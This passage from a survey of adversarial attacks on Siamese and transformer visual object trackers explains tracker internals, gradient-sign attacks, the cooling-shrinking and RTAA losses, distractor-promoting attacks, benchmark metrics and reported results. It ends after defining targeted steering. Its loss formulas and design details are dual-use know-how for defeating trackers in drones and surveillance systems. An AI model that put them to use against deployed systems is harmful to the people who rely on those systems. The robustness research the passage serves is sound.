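# Adversarial attacks on Siamese and transformer single-object visual trackers

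## How single-object trackers work and how attacks on them are measured

A single-object tracker is a computer-vision program that follows one object through a video. A user draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the object in the first frame, and the tracker returns a box for the same object in every later frame. The object can be of any kind, even one that did not appear in the tracker's training videos. Surveillance systems, self-driving cars and drones that follow a person or vehicle use these trackers.

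An adversarial attack on a tracker is a small, deliberately computed change to the pixels of the video that makes the tracker lose the object, draw a wrong box or follow a false path. Researchers first found such attacks against image classifiers, which assign a label to a single picture. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an early study of attacks on trackers, pointed out that video makes the attacker's task harder because frames arrive one at a time. The attacker cannot alter earlier frames or look ahead to later ones, and has to finish each change before the next frame arrives. But a tracker uses its box from one frame to decide which part of the next frame to examine, so a single error caused by the attacker can lead to more.

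### One frame through a Siamese tracker

Most of the early attacks had Siamese trackers as their victims. Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016), in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*, described an influential one, SiamFC. It works on two crops. The template $z$ shows the object in the first frame. The search region $x$ is a larger crop of the current frame, taken around the last predicted position. One convolutional network $\varphi$ turns both crops into grids of features, numbers that describe the visual content near each point. The tracker then slides the template's grid over the search region's grid and takes an inner product at each offset:

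$$f(z,x) = \varphi(z) * \varphi(x) + b$$

Here $*$ is cross-correlation and $b$ is a constant. A high value means the patch at that position resembles the template. In SiamFC the template yields a 6 by 6 grid and the search region a 22 by 22 grid, so the result is a 17 by 17 map of scores. The tracker computes $\varphi(z)$ once and keeps it for the whole video.

SiamFC finds a position but has no direct way to measure size, so it repeats the search at several scales. *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2018) introduced SiamRPN, which avoids this repetition by using a second output to predict the box itself. It ran at 160 frames per second. *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) replaced SiamRPN's shallow feature network with a much deeper one, ResNet-50, and the resulting tracker became a common target in attack papers. The steps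 below follow the version that OpenMMLab, an open-source computer-vision project, published in *Source code for mmtrack.models.sot.siamrpn* and *Source code for mmtrack.models.track_heads.siamese_rpn_head*.

**Cropping.** For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, the tracker adds a margin of background and cuts out a square. The sides of the template crop and the search crop are

$$s_z = \sqrt{(w+p)(h+p)}, \qquad p = \frac{w+h}{2}, \qquad s_x = \frac{255}{127}\, s_z$$

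The tracker resizes the template crop to 127 by 127 pixels and the search crop to 255 by 255. For an object of 60 by 60 pixels, $p$ is 60, so the template crop covers 120 pixels a side and the search crop about 241. If a crop extends past the edge of the frame, the tracker fills the gap with the frame's average colour.

**Correlation.** The tracker correlates the two sets of features twice, once to decide where the object is and once to measure its box. In the notation of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *SiamFC++*,

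$$f_i(z,x) = \psi_i(\varphi(z)) \star \psi_i(\varphi(x)), \qquad i \in \{\mathrm{cls}, \mathrm{reg}\}$$

where $\psi_i$ stands for a few extra layers that adapt the shared features to each task. SiamRPN++ correlates each feature channel separately and merges the channels afterwards, which takes a tenth of the parameters of SiamRPN's correlation layer. It does this at three depths of ResNet-50 and adds the results with learned weights. The outputs are grids of 25 by 25 positions.

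**Classification map and regression output.** Every position on the grid carries several anchors, reference boxes of fixed size and shape, an idea from the object detector *Faster R-CNN* (2015). For each anchor the classification map gives a probability that it contains the object. The regression output gives four numbers $(d_x, d_y, d_w, d_h)$, which turn an anchor with centre $(x_a, y_a)$ and size $(w_a, h_a)$ into a candidate box:

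$$x = x_a + w_a d_x, \quad y = y_a + h_a d_y, \quad w = w_a e^{d_w}, \quad h = h_a e^{d_h}$$

The exponential makes the size sensitive to modest changes in the output. Lowering $d_w$ by 0.69 halves the width of the box.

**Size penalty.** Real objects seldom change size or shape abruptly between frames, so the tracker multiplies each candidate's probability $c$ by

$$q = \exp\left(-k\left[\max\left(\tfrac{r}{r'},\tfrac{r'}{r}\right)\max\left(\tfrac{s}{s'},\tfrac{s'}{s}\right) - 1\right]\right)$$

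where $r$ is the candidate's ratio of width to height, $s$ is its size with the margin included, and $r'$ and $s'$ are the values for the previous box. (Xu and colleagues print the exponent without the minus sign, which would reward change.) The configuration file, OpenMMLab's *An example of SiameseRPN++*, sets $k$ to 0.05. That is a weak brake: a candidate with half the previous width and height keeps 95% of its score.

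**Cosine window.** The tracker also favours positions near the last prediction. It blends the penalised score with a window $\omega$ that equals 1 at the centre of the search region and falls to 0 at the edge:

$$\tilde{c} = (1-\Omega)\, q\, c + \Omega\, \omega$$

With OpenMMLab's $\Omega$ of 0.42, the window matters far more than the size penalty. A candidate at the edge with a raw score of 1 ends up with 0.58, so a candidate of unchanged size at the centre can beat it with a raw score of 0.28. An attacker who wants the box to jump to the edge in one frame therefore has to lower the scores around the true object as well as raise a score elsewhere. If every score collapses, the window alone determines the choice and the box stays about where it was. Xu and colleagues concluded that a false high score usually does more harm than a missed detection, because it sets off drift.

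**Final box.** The tracker picks the candidate with the highest blended score. It moves the box's centre to the candidate's centre, but changes the width and height by only a fraction, $0.38\,q\,c$, of their difference from the candidate's. If an attack makes the tracker pick a candidate that measures 30 by 30 pixels and has a probability of 0.9, the 60-pixel box shrinks to about 50 pixels in one frame.

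The new box sets the centre and size of the next search region. In the shrinking example, the region falls from 241 pixels a side to about 202, so it covers less of the scene and a moving object can leave it sooner.

Position errors carry over in the same way. The 60-pixel object lies wholly outside the 241-pixel crop once its centre is more than about 150 pixels from the crop's centre along either axis, and the tracker then cannot find it in that frame. An attack can cause this in two frames. Neighbouring positions on the score grid are 8 pixels apart in the resized crop, or about 7.6 pixels in the original frame, so the outermost anchors are roughly 91 pixels from the centre. If an attack moves the box that far while the object stands still, the object sits at the opposite edge of the next crop, where the cosine window adds nothing to its score. A second jump in the same direction takes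 it out of view. In one example from *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the tracker recovered the object only when the object happened to return to where the tracker had lost it.

The tracker's own confidence score is a poor indicator of whether it has lost its target. Xu and colleagues recorded the highest score that SiamRPN++ produced in each frame of VOT2018, a standard set of test videos, and found that scores from frames where it had lost the target overlapped heavily with scores from frames where it had not. They attributed this to the use of anchors, because the score measures how well an anchor matches the object, and a nearby rock or face can also fit an anchor well.

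### Transformer trackers

Transformer trackers keep the two crops and the predicted box but replace correlation with attention. They cut both crops into small patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. Each token produces a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the network updates the tokens with $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^{T}/\sqrt{d})\,v$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Each patch of the search region takes in information from every template patch, and more from those whose keys better match its query. This exchange happens in every layer, whereas a Siamese tracker compares the crops only after extracting their features. According to *LoopTrack* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the dominant design now runs the template and search region together through a single stack of such layers, often 18, 24 or even 40 of them. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *SOTA Visual Object Tracking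 benchmarks and papers with code*, a leaderboard that gathers published results, ranked MCITrack first on LaSOT and TrackingNet, LoRAT first on UAV123 and SAM2.1++ first on VOT2020. SUTrack and ProContEXT each led one of its two GOT-10k boards. The organisers of the yearly VOT challenge also see promise in models built for video segmentation, which outline the object pixel by pixel (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025, *Visual object tracking and segmentation challenge workshop*).

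### Adversarial examples and gradient-sign methods

An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that looks almost the same as $x$ but makes a network give a wrong output. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Many attacks measure this size with the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, each value can change by at most 8.

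The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker chooses a loss $L$ that grows as the tracker's output gets worse. It might be the best score among boxes away from the object minus the score of the correct box. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of that loss for every pixel value, and the attacker moves each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

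$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

The method assumes that neural networks are nearly linear. If so, the loss rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A search region of 255 by 255 pixels has 195,075 colour values, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the output.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

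$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i))\right)$$

The clip operation brings every pixel value back within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the valid colour range. To steer a tracker to a chosen position, an attacker reverses the sign of the step and uses a loss that measures the distance from that position.

Guo and colleagues measured how much repeating the gradient step matters when attacking a tracker. They attacked a SiamRPN tracker that uses a small feature network, frame by frame on the OTB100 videos, and tried to move its predictions to chosen positions. FGSM succeeded 8.0% of the time and BIM, with ten steps, 69.6%. BIM also changed the image more, by 5.88 levels per value on average against 1.24. The larger change does not explain the whole gap, because C&W, an iterative method that searches for a small perturbation by optimisation,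 succeeded 57.7% of the time with an average change of 1.31 levels, about the same as FGSM's. Repetition also slows the attack. BIM took 326 milliseconds per frame, about three frames per second, and even FGSM's 56 milliseconds is too slow for ordinary video at 25 frames per second. Some attackers avoid the repeated gradient steps by training a perturbation generator beforehand, a network that produces the change in a single pass.

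### What an attacker can change and know

Attacks on the template alter the crop from the first frame. If the tracker never replaces its template, one alteration is enough, because the tracker compares every later frame with the corrupted crop. Attacks on the search region need a new perturbation for each frame, or one pattern that works on many. Both kinds of attack usually assume that the attacker has access to the tracker's software and can edit the crop after the tracker has cut it out. Altering the whole frame before it reaches the tracker requires only control of the video feed, but the tracker then crops and resizes the image, which can blur a finely tuned pattern. A physical attack places an object in the scene, such as a printed poster, which has to work from changing angles and through camera noise. An early physical attack fooled GOTURN, a simple tracker with low accuracy on modern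 benchmarks.

Papers also differ in how they limit perturbations. Yan and colleagues trained their generator with a loss term that discourages large perturbations, but set no fixed maximum per pixel. Such an attack is hard to compare with one that stays within a strict $\epsilon$ unless both papers report the perturbations their attacks produced.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the tracker. A white-box attacker has the victim tracker's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Without this access, a black-box attacker either queries the tracker repeatedly and observes its outputs, or computes the perturbation on another tracker and relies on it transferring to the victim. White-box results show what a well-informed attacker could do, but they are weak evidence of how easily an outsider could break a deployed system. An attack can fall between these categories.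 Yan and colleagues needed full access to SiamRPN++ to train their generator, but the finished generator needs only the image, and they used it against other trackers too.

### How researchers score the damage

Most measures start from intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $A$ and the true box $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

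Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Two boxes of 60 by 60 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, have an IoU of 0.5.

Precision at 20 pixels is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true centre. This limit is lenient for small objects, so some benchmarks also report a normalised version that accounts for the object's size. Precision doesn't depend on the size of the predicted box, so it may not reveal an attack that changes only the size. If an attack shrinks a correct 60-pixel square box to 30 pixels around the same centre, precision remains perfect while the IoU drops to 0.25.

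Success is the share of frames in which the IoU exceeds a threshold. Researchers plot it for thresholds from 0 to 1 and report the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the average IoU over all frames. GOT-10k uses that average, called average overlap (AO), along with the success rates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

These scores usually come from a one-pass evaluation, in which the tracker starts in the first frame and is not restarted if it fails. The score therefore depends heavily on when the tracker fails. If a tracker averages an IoU of 0.8 until it permanently loses its object, it scores 0.08 when the loss comes after 100 frames of a 1,000-frame video and 0.72 when it comes after 900. A brief attack near the start can lower the score more than a long one near the end.

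VOT, a yearly tracking challenge, measures the quality of the boxes separately from the number of failures. In VOT2018, a tracker failed when its predicted box no longer overlapped the true one. The evaluation software then waited five frames and restarted the tracker with the correct box. Accuracy was the average IoU while the tracker was following the object. Robustness was the number of failures, usually published per hundred frames, so lower was better. Because the software restarted the tracker after every failure, only a one-pass evaluation can show how long an attacked tracker would have stayed lost.

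VOT2022 instead started the tracker from several points in each video and did not restart it after a failure. It defined robustness as the share of frames tracked before failure, so a higher number is better. A successful attack therefore lowers robustness in a VOT2022 table but raises it in a VOT2018 table.

Expected average overlap (EAO) combines accuracy and robustness in one number. It estimates the average IoU that a tracker would reach on a short video of typical length, with zeros for all frames after a failure:

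$$\mathrm{EAO} = \frac{1}{N_{hi}-N_{lo}+1} \sum_{N=N_{lo}}^{N_{hi}} \hat{\Phi}_N$$

where $\hat{\Phi}_N$ is the expected average IoU over the first $N$ frames and $N_{lo}$ to $N_{hi}$ is the range of typical lengths. The comparison by Xu and colleagues on VOT2018 shows why a single number helps. SiamRPN++ drew slightly better boxes than the larger version of their own SiamFC++, with an accuracy of 0.600 against 0.587, but it failed more often, 0.234 against 0.183. Its EAO was lower, 0.414 against 0.426.

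### The benchmarks

The table describes the datasets that recur in the attack literature. It gives scores without any attack, using the results Xu and colleagues listed for SiamRPN++ in 2019 and the best results on Wizwand's leaderboards in mid-2026.

| Benchmark | Videos | SiamRPN++ | Best in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 (also OTB2015) | 100 videos, one of the oldest standard tests | 69.6 AUC | 73.6 AUC (ETCTrack) |
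| LaSOT | 1,400 videos, 280 of them for testing | 49.6 AUC | 76.6 AUC (MCITrack) |
| GOT-10k | 10,000 training and 180 test videos, with no object classes in common | 51.8 AO | 81.5 AO (SUTrack) or 84.7 AO (ProContEXT) |
| UAV123 | 123 videos filmed from drones | not listed | 72.5 AUC (LoRAT) |
| VOT | a new edition each year; 60 short videos in 2018 | 0.414 EAO (VOT2018) | 0.729 EAO (VOT2020, SAM2.1++) |

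The two VOT figures come from different editions with different rules, so the gap between them does not measure progress. The best score is 27 points higher than SiamRPN++'s on LaSOT, but only 4 points higher on OTB100. On clean video, OTB100 now barely separates old trackers from new ones, though their scores can still differ widely under attack. The choice of datasets has also changed. Guo and colleagues tested on OTB100, VOT2018, UAV123 and LaSOT, whereas *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) used VOT2022, UAV123, GOT-10k and DAVIS2016, a video segmentation dataset. Only UAV123 appears in both, so the score drops in one study can seldom be compared directly with those in the other.

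## Attacks that suppress the target's score or distort its box

A Siamese tracker picks a position from its classification map and reads the box from its regression output, so an attacker can corrupt either. Lowering the scores around the object makes the tracker miss it. Corrupting the regression output produces a wrong box even when the position is right. Both errors carry over to the next frame because its search region depends on the latest box.

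Errors in size compound across frames because the anchors have a fixed size in the resized crop, while the part of the scene that the crop covers shrinks with the box. A perturbation that keeps producing the same regression output, such as "half as wide as the anchor", therefore shrinks the box by a similar proportion in every frame. With the settings in OpenMMLab's code, a candidate with half the current box's width and height and a probability of 0.55 shrinks the box by about 10% in each dimension. After ten such frames, the box is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of its original width.

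For the 60-pixel object in the earlier examples, the box is then 21 pixels wide and the search region has shrunk from 241 pixels a side to 84. The tracker enlarges that region to the usual 255 pixels, so it has to match an object 64 pixels wide in the template to one about 182 pixels wide in the crop, nearly three times as large. Even if the box is still centred on the object, its IoU is only 0.12.

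### The cooling-shrinking attack

The cooling-shrinking attack of Yan and colleagues corrupts both outputs of SiamRPN++. It lowers the hot spot that the object produces on the heatmap ("cooling") and makes the predicted box smaller ("shrinking"). The method trains a perturbation generator to do both, using a loss with three terms.

To locate the object on the heatmap during training, Yan and colleagues ran the tracker on the clean search region and converted its scores to probabilities. They then built a binary mask $A$, set to 1 for every anchor whose target probability reached a threshold and 0 for the rest. Next, they ran the tracker on the perturbed region and applied the cooling and shrinking terms only where the mask was 1. A mask taken from the perturbed heatmap would not work as well, because anchors would drop out of it as their scores fell, and training would stop lowering those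 scores.

The cooling term is

$$L_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}\max\left(f_i^{+}-f_i^{-},\; m_c\right)$$

where $f_i^{+}$ and $f_i^{-}$ are the scores for "target" and "background" at anchor $i$ in the perturbed region, $N$ is the number of anchors and $m_c$ is a margin of -5. The tracker converts the gap between the two scores into a target probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_i^{+}-f_i^{-})}}$$

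A gap of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a gap of -5 gives about 0.7%. Below -5 the term stays constant, so lowering the score further does not reduce the loss. Yan and colleagues added the margin because a loss that could fall without limit would make the size of the perturbation hard to control.

The shrinking term uses the regression outputs for width and height, $d_w$ and $d_h$, at the same anchors:

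$$L_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}\left[\max\left(d_{w,i},\; m_w\right)+\max\left(d_{h,i},\; m_h\right)\right]$$

Its margins are also -5, but here the limit is much further away. The tracker takes the exponential of these outputs, so -5 means a box 0.7% as wide as its anchor. The size penalty would cut such a candidate's score to less than a thousandth of its original value. The tracker would then choose another candidate, so moderate shrinkage repeated over many frames does more damage.

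Cooling can also interfere with shrinking. In OpenMMLab's version of the tracker, the box's size moves towards the winning candidate's size by a fraction that depends on that candidate's probability. If cooling lowers the probability to 0.7%, the box covers less than 0.3% of the difference in one frame and hardly shrinks. The shrinking term therefore has the most effect when cooling is incomplete.

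The third term, $L_2$, measures the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed crops and keeps the change hard to see. The full loss is

$$L = 0.1\,L_C + 1\,L_S + 500\,L_2$$

A larger weight on $L_2$ gives a fainter perturbation and a weaker attack.

The generator is a U-Net, a network that reduces an image in several stages and then enlarges it back to full size. Yan and colleagues trained separate generators for templates and search regions. U-Nets work best with sides that are powers of two, so they padded the 127-pixel template to 128 pixels and enlarged the 255-pixel search region to 512, and restored the original sizes afterwards. Many earlier generators learned alongside a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell altered images from real ones. Yan and colleagues left it out, because the distance term already keeps the images similar and two networks that learn together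 are hard to balance. (Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe the attack as a pair of generative adversarial networks, which would include discriminators.)

Yan and colleagues trained the generator on GOT-10k with the tracker's parameters frozen. Each step used one template and up to 15 search regions from the same video. They cropped each region around the object's true position in the preceding frame, so the generator learned from views in which the tracker had not yet drifted. The trained generator took less than 9 milliseconds per search region and less than 3 milliseconds per template on a 2018 graphics card.

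The table gives their results for SiamRPN++. In the last row, the generator trained on search regions perturbed the template as well.

| Perturbed input | OTB100 success | OTB100 precision | LaSOT success | VOT2018 EAO | VOT2018 failure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.696 | 0.914 | 0.496 | 0.414 | 0.234 |
| Template | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.393 | 0.123 | 1.147 |
| Search region | 0.349 | 0.491 | 0.180 | 0.073 | 2.074 |
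| Both | 0.324 | 0.471 | 0.168 | 0.073 | 2.013 |

Perturbing the search region halved the success score on OTB100, and perturbing the template as well added little. Perturbing only the template reduced the success score by 24% on OTB100 and the expected average overlap (EAO) by 70% on VOT2018. The search-region attack increased failures on VOT2018 almost ninefold, while accuracy fell only from 0.600 to 0.486. VOT2018 restarts the tracker with a correct box after each failure, which interrupts any gradual shrinking of the predicted box.

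Yan and colleagues also trained generators without the shrinking term and compared them on OTB100 and LaSOT. The term made attacks on the search region clearly stronger but attacks on the template weaker. A search-region attack can renew the false size in every frame, so small reductions add up, whereas a template attack must mislead the tracker for the whole video with one faint perturbation. Yan and colleagues found that it was already hard to train the generator to balance the cooling and distance terms, and they argued that adding a third term made training harder and left the classification map less damaged. That is plausible, but they only compared generators with and without the shrinking term, so giving it a smaller weight might have avoided the problem.

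Heavy random noise did almost as much damage. At the stronger of two settings, Gaussian noise and impulse noise each lowered OTB100 success to 0.389, compared with 0.349 for the search-region attack. However, the noise was plainly visible, so the trained perturbation's main advantage is that it is harder to see.

### The RTAA attack

In *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020) corrupted the same two outputs without training a generator. Their attack, known as RTAA, computes new gradients through the tracker in every frame.

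The attacker starts with the box that the tracker predicted in the previous frame. Candidates that overlap this box enough get the label "target" and the others get "background". The previous box also supplies the supposedly correct position and size, so the attacker needs no hand-drawn boxes after the first frame. The attacker then makes a false copy of the labels. In the copy, "target" and "background" change places, and the box moves by a random offset and changes size by a random factor:

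$$x^{*}=x+\delta_{\text{offset}},\quad y^{*}=y+\delta_{\text{offset}},\quad w^{*}=w\,\delta_{\text{scale}},\quad h^{*}=h\,\delta_{\text{scale}}$$

The adversarial loss compares how badly the tracker's outputs fit the two sets of labels, summed over all candidates:

$$L_{adv}=\sum_{n}\left[L_c(p_c)-L_c(p_c^{*})\right]+\lambda\left[L_r(p_r)-L_r(p_r^{*})\right]$$

Here $L_c$ and $L_r$ are the tracker's training losses for classification and regression, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the original labels, the starred versions are the false labels, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The loss rises as the outputs move away from the original labels and towards the false ones. Jia and colleagues describe the attack as minimising this loss, but their algorithm adds the sign of the gradient to the image, which increases the loss and harms the tracker.

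The classification part is closely related to the cooling term. If $L_c$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, the difference for a candidate labelled "target" works out as

$$-\ln p + \ln(1-p) = f^{-}-f^{+}$$

This is the same score gap with its sign reversed. RTAA raises this quantity without a margin, so it keeps lowering a target score that is already low. It also raises the score of every background candidate, whereas the cooling term does not act on the background.

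The attacker takes $M$ gradient steps in each frame and changes every pixel value by $\epsilon/M$ per step, with $\epsilon$ set to 10. The next frame starts with the perturbation from the last one already added. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the old perturbation is a better starting point than a clean image, and reusing it made the attack stronger in tests on OTB100. However, the steps taken in one frame can change a pixel value by the full 10, and the printed algorithm has no clipping step to keep the sum of old and new changes within that limit.

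Jia and colleagues tested the attack on DaSiamRPN, a version of SiamRPN trained with extra examples of distracting objects. Success on OTB100 fell from 0.655 to 0.050. On UAV123 it fell by 95.6%. They also added random noise of the same strength as a control:

| DaSiamRPN | VOT2018 EAO | VOT2018 failure score | VOT2016 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.380 | 0.272 | 0.439 |
| Random noise | 0.223 | 0.529 | 0.336 |
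| RTAA | 0.097 | 1.447 | 0.078 |

On VOT2018, the attack lowered EAO from 0.380 to 0.097, but random noise alone caused more than half of that drop. The pattern computed from gradients still mattered a great deal, since it produced almost three times as many failures as the noise.

The effect of random noise depends on the benchmark as well as the tracker. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the attack on SiamRPN++. Its OTB100 success fell from 0.695 to only 0.667 under random noise, but to 0.038 under RTAA. On VOT2018, the same noise lowered the EAO by about a third, from 0.415 to 0.284, and RTAA lowered it to 0.082. A drop in EAO is therefore hard to interpret without a random-noise control.

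### Why attacks on the box do more damage

Jia and colleagues attacked DaSiamRPN's class and box outputs on OTB100, both separately and together. False boxes hurt the tracker more than false class labels did, and combining them hurt it most. In their 2024 experiments, they found the same order for SiamRPN++ on OTB100 and UAV123.

The tracker's cosine window is a likely reason. When an attack lowers all the scores near the object, the window holds the box roughly in place. With OpenMMLab's settings, a distractor at the edge needs a raw score above 0.73 to beat a candidate at the centre whose score the attack has cut to 0.007. The box may therefore still overlap a slow-moving object for some time.

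A false offset has no comparable limit, because the window weights each anchor by its place on the grid before the regression output moves the box away from that anchor. The tracker then adopts the new centre in full. If the winning anchor sits at the centre of the crop and is as wide as the 60-pixel object, a horizontal output of 0.5 moves the box by 30 pixels and reduces the IoU to 0.33. Five such moves in the same direction put a stationary object at the limit of the search region. Jia and colleagues also saw less damage on RT-MDNet than on DaSiamRPN. RT-MDNet has no regression output to attack, but the two trackers differ in other ways as well.

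### Speed and persistence

The cooling-shrinking attack and RTAA suit different attackers. Yan and colleagues' cooling-shrinking generator runs once per frame, while RTAA needs the tracker's gradients at every step of every frame. In the 2024 tests, RTAA slowed SiamRPN++ from about 75 frames per second to 1.8. An attacker could use RTAA to prepare a recorded video, but it would be too slow for a live camera.

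RTAA does far more damage in one-pass evaluation. When both attacks perturb the search region, SiamRPN++ has a success score of 0.349 on OTB100 under cooling-shrinking and 0.038 under RTAA. On VOT2018, however, cooling-shrinking produces a slightly lower EAO (0.073 against 0.082) and a higher failure score (2.07 against 1.68). Because only VOT2018 restarts a lost tracker, the scores suggest that cooling-shrinking is at least as good at causing a first failure and RTAA is better at preventing recovery.

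The designs of the two attacks are consistent with that explanation. RTAA recomputes its labels from the tracker's latest box, wherever it is. The cooling-shrinking generator was trained only on crops centred near the object, so it may have little useful effect once the tracker has drifted. However, the two results come from different laboratories that used different perturbation limits, so nobody has isolated this cause.

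RTAA also takes time to work. In 2024, Jia and colleagues counted a tracker as completely lost when its box missed the object in five consecutive frames. Under RTAA, SiamRPN++ was lost by this measure after an average of 34 frames on OTB100, 61 on LaSOT and 87 on UAV123, or about 1.4 to 3.5 seconds at 25 frames per second. LaSOT videos average more than 2,500 frames, so the tracker was lost for nearly all of a typical video, which explains the near-zero scores.

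Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, retrained or reran older attacks, including cooling-shrinking and RTAA, on AVTrack, a transformer tracker for drones that saves time by skipping some of its layers. Every pixel value could change by at most 3.1% of its range, about 8 levels out of 255. On DTB70, a set of drone videos, success was 65.0 without an attack, 61.8 with random noise, 47.6 under cooling-shrinking and 12.4 under RTAA. RTAA's advantage over cooling-shrinking therefore does not depend on a looser limit.

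Cooling-shrinking did less damage there than the single-step FGSM, which lowered success to 34.7. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues had warned that the cooling-shrinking loss is closely tied to Siamese trackers and hard to apply to others. Its weak result may also reflect limited tuning, since Liang and colleagues ran these attacks as baselines for one of their own. Their timings are also less favourable to the generator. AVTrack ran at 79.5 frames per second alone, 17.0 under cooling-shrinking and 4.6 under RTAA. The generator was still much faster than RTAA's repeated gradient steps, but too slow to keep up with ordinary video.

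RTAA needs a list of candidates with scores and boxes. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues point out that newer transformer trackers such as MixFormer and ROMTrack output a box without exposing such a list. An attacker needs a different loss for these trackers.

### Suppressing the target and promoting a distractor

The cooling term lowers the target's score but does not raise the score of anything else. Two attacks from 2026 give the tracker something else to follow by exploiting distractors, which are other objects in the scene that resemble the target.

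In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM2, a video segmentation model that outlines an object and stores information from earlier frames. They argue that attack losses written for Siamese trackers do not transfer easily to such a model. Their attack, DistractAttack, runs a clean copy of the tracker beside the attacked one. It collects regions that look like the target, appear in candidate masks that SAM2 rejected, or draw the attacked copy's attention away from the target.

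The loss then suppresses the predicted mask only inside the target's true outline (as the clean copy predicts it) and strengthens the mask over the collected distractors. Some earlier attacks on segmentation models also suppressed the background, which left the tracker with no other region to move to. Gebremedhin and colleagues also found that promoting many regions at once weakens the attack, because SAM2 follows a single object and unrelated alternatives compete. They gave more weight to distractors that had recurred in earlier frames. A third term makes the target's features resemble those of the distractors, because SAM2 might otherwise recognise the target and return to it.

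The attack applies one perturbation to every frame of a video. It made SAM2 drift off the target 4.4 times as often as the nearest competing method did, and wrongly predict that the target was absent 7.3 times as often as the nearest competitor. The attack is still untargeted because the attacker does not choose the distractor in advance.

*Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* (2026) describes a related method for several types of tracker. It uses a text description of the target to find regions in several frames that are similar in both appearance and meaning, whereas earlier methods picked regions at random. It then perturbs the search region's features, which makes the tracker's classification of foreground and background less certain and causes the box to drift gradually. Both methods depend on the scene, because a lone boat on open water has fewer distractors around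 it than a runner in a race.

### Where the perturbation concentrates

Yan and colleagues magnified the differences between clean and perturbed search regions tenfold and found that most of the change lay on the tracked object, although the generator's loss does not specify where to put it. The distance term in the loss penalizes change anywhere in the crop, while the cooling and shrinking terms reward only effects at anchors that match the object. Changing the object's own pixels produces those effects with the smallest distance penalty.

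RTAA spreads its changes over the whole crop because the sign function discards the size of each gradient. Jia and colleagues found no obvious difference in damage when they removed the sign function, so the even spread probably doesn't explain RTAA's strength.

A per-pixel limit alone gives an attacker no reason to concentrate changes on the target, because changing the background does not reduce how much the target's pixels can change. Concentrating the changes helps when the attacker also tries to keep the total change small. Liang and colleagues' attack combines a per-pixel limit with a penalty on total change. Its generator ranks patches of the search region by attention, applies its full signal to the highest-ranked patches and adds only half-strength noise to the rest. With this ranking, the attack reduced AVTrack's success score to 8.2 on DTB70 and 8.5 on UAVDT, another set of drone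 videos, compared with 19.8 and 13.5 without it.

*Attack Intensity is Target-Related* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the perturbation much further. The attack changes only a small set of key pixels in the first frame and leaves later frames unchanged, yet it still degrades tracking significantly. Limiting the attack to the first frame already reduces the number of pixels it can alter from about 32.5 million, in the resized search crops of a 500-frame video, to the 16,129 in the template crop. The method reduces the number further by adapting the sparsity of the perturbation to the scene. Altering few pixels does not guarantee that the attack is hidden, because a strong change to a handful of pixels can be easier to notice than a faint change to all of them.

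They used the method to test whether some objects are easier to attack than others. The perturbation needed to mislead a tracker depended strongly on the target's appearance, including its visual complexity and number of distinct regions. Most attack papers apply one perturbation budget $\epsilon$ to every video and report the average score. The same $\epsilon$ may be far more than needed for one object and too little for another, so the same attack on the same tracker can give different averages on datasets with different kinds of objects.

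## Attacks that steer the tracker along a chosen path

Some attackers need to control where the tracker's box goes, which an attack that only lowers scores or distorts boxes does not let them do. For example, if a drone uses a tracker to follow a person, an attacker who controls the box can control the drone's flight. Guo and colleagues designed SPARK both to make Siamese trackers lose an object and to steer them, and formally defined each goal.

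### Untargeted and targeted goals

Let $x_t$ be a clean frame, $x'_t$ its attacked version and $B(\cdot)$ the box that the tracker predicts. An untargeted attack has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B(x'_t),\,B(x_t)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

The attacked box may land anywhere that does not overlap the box the tracker would have drawn on the clean frame. Under this definition of success, the attacker does not need to mark the object by hand. The result can also conflict with the usual scores, because a box that avoids a wrong clean prediction may land on the object.

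A targeted attack prescribes a path of points $p_t$:

$$\mathrm{centre}(B(x'_t)) = p_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

This definition fixes the centre of the box and leaves its size free.

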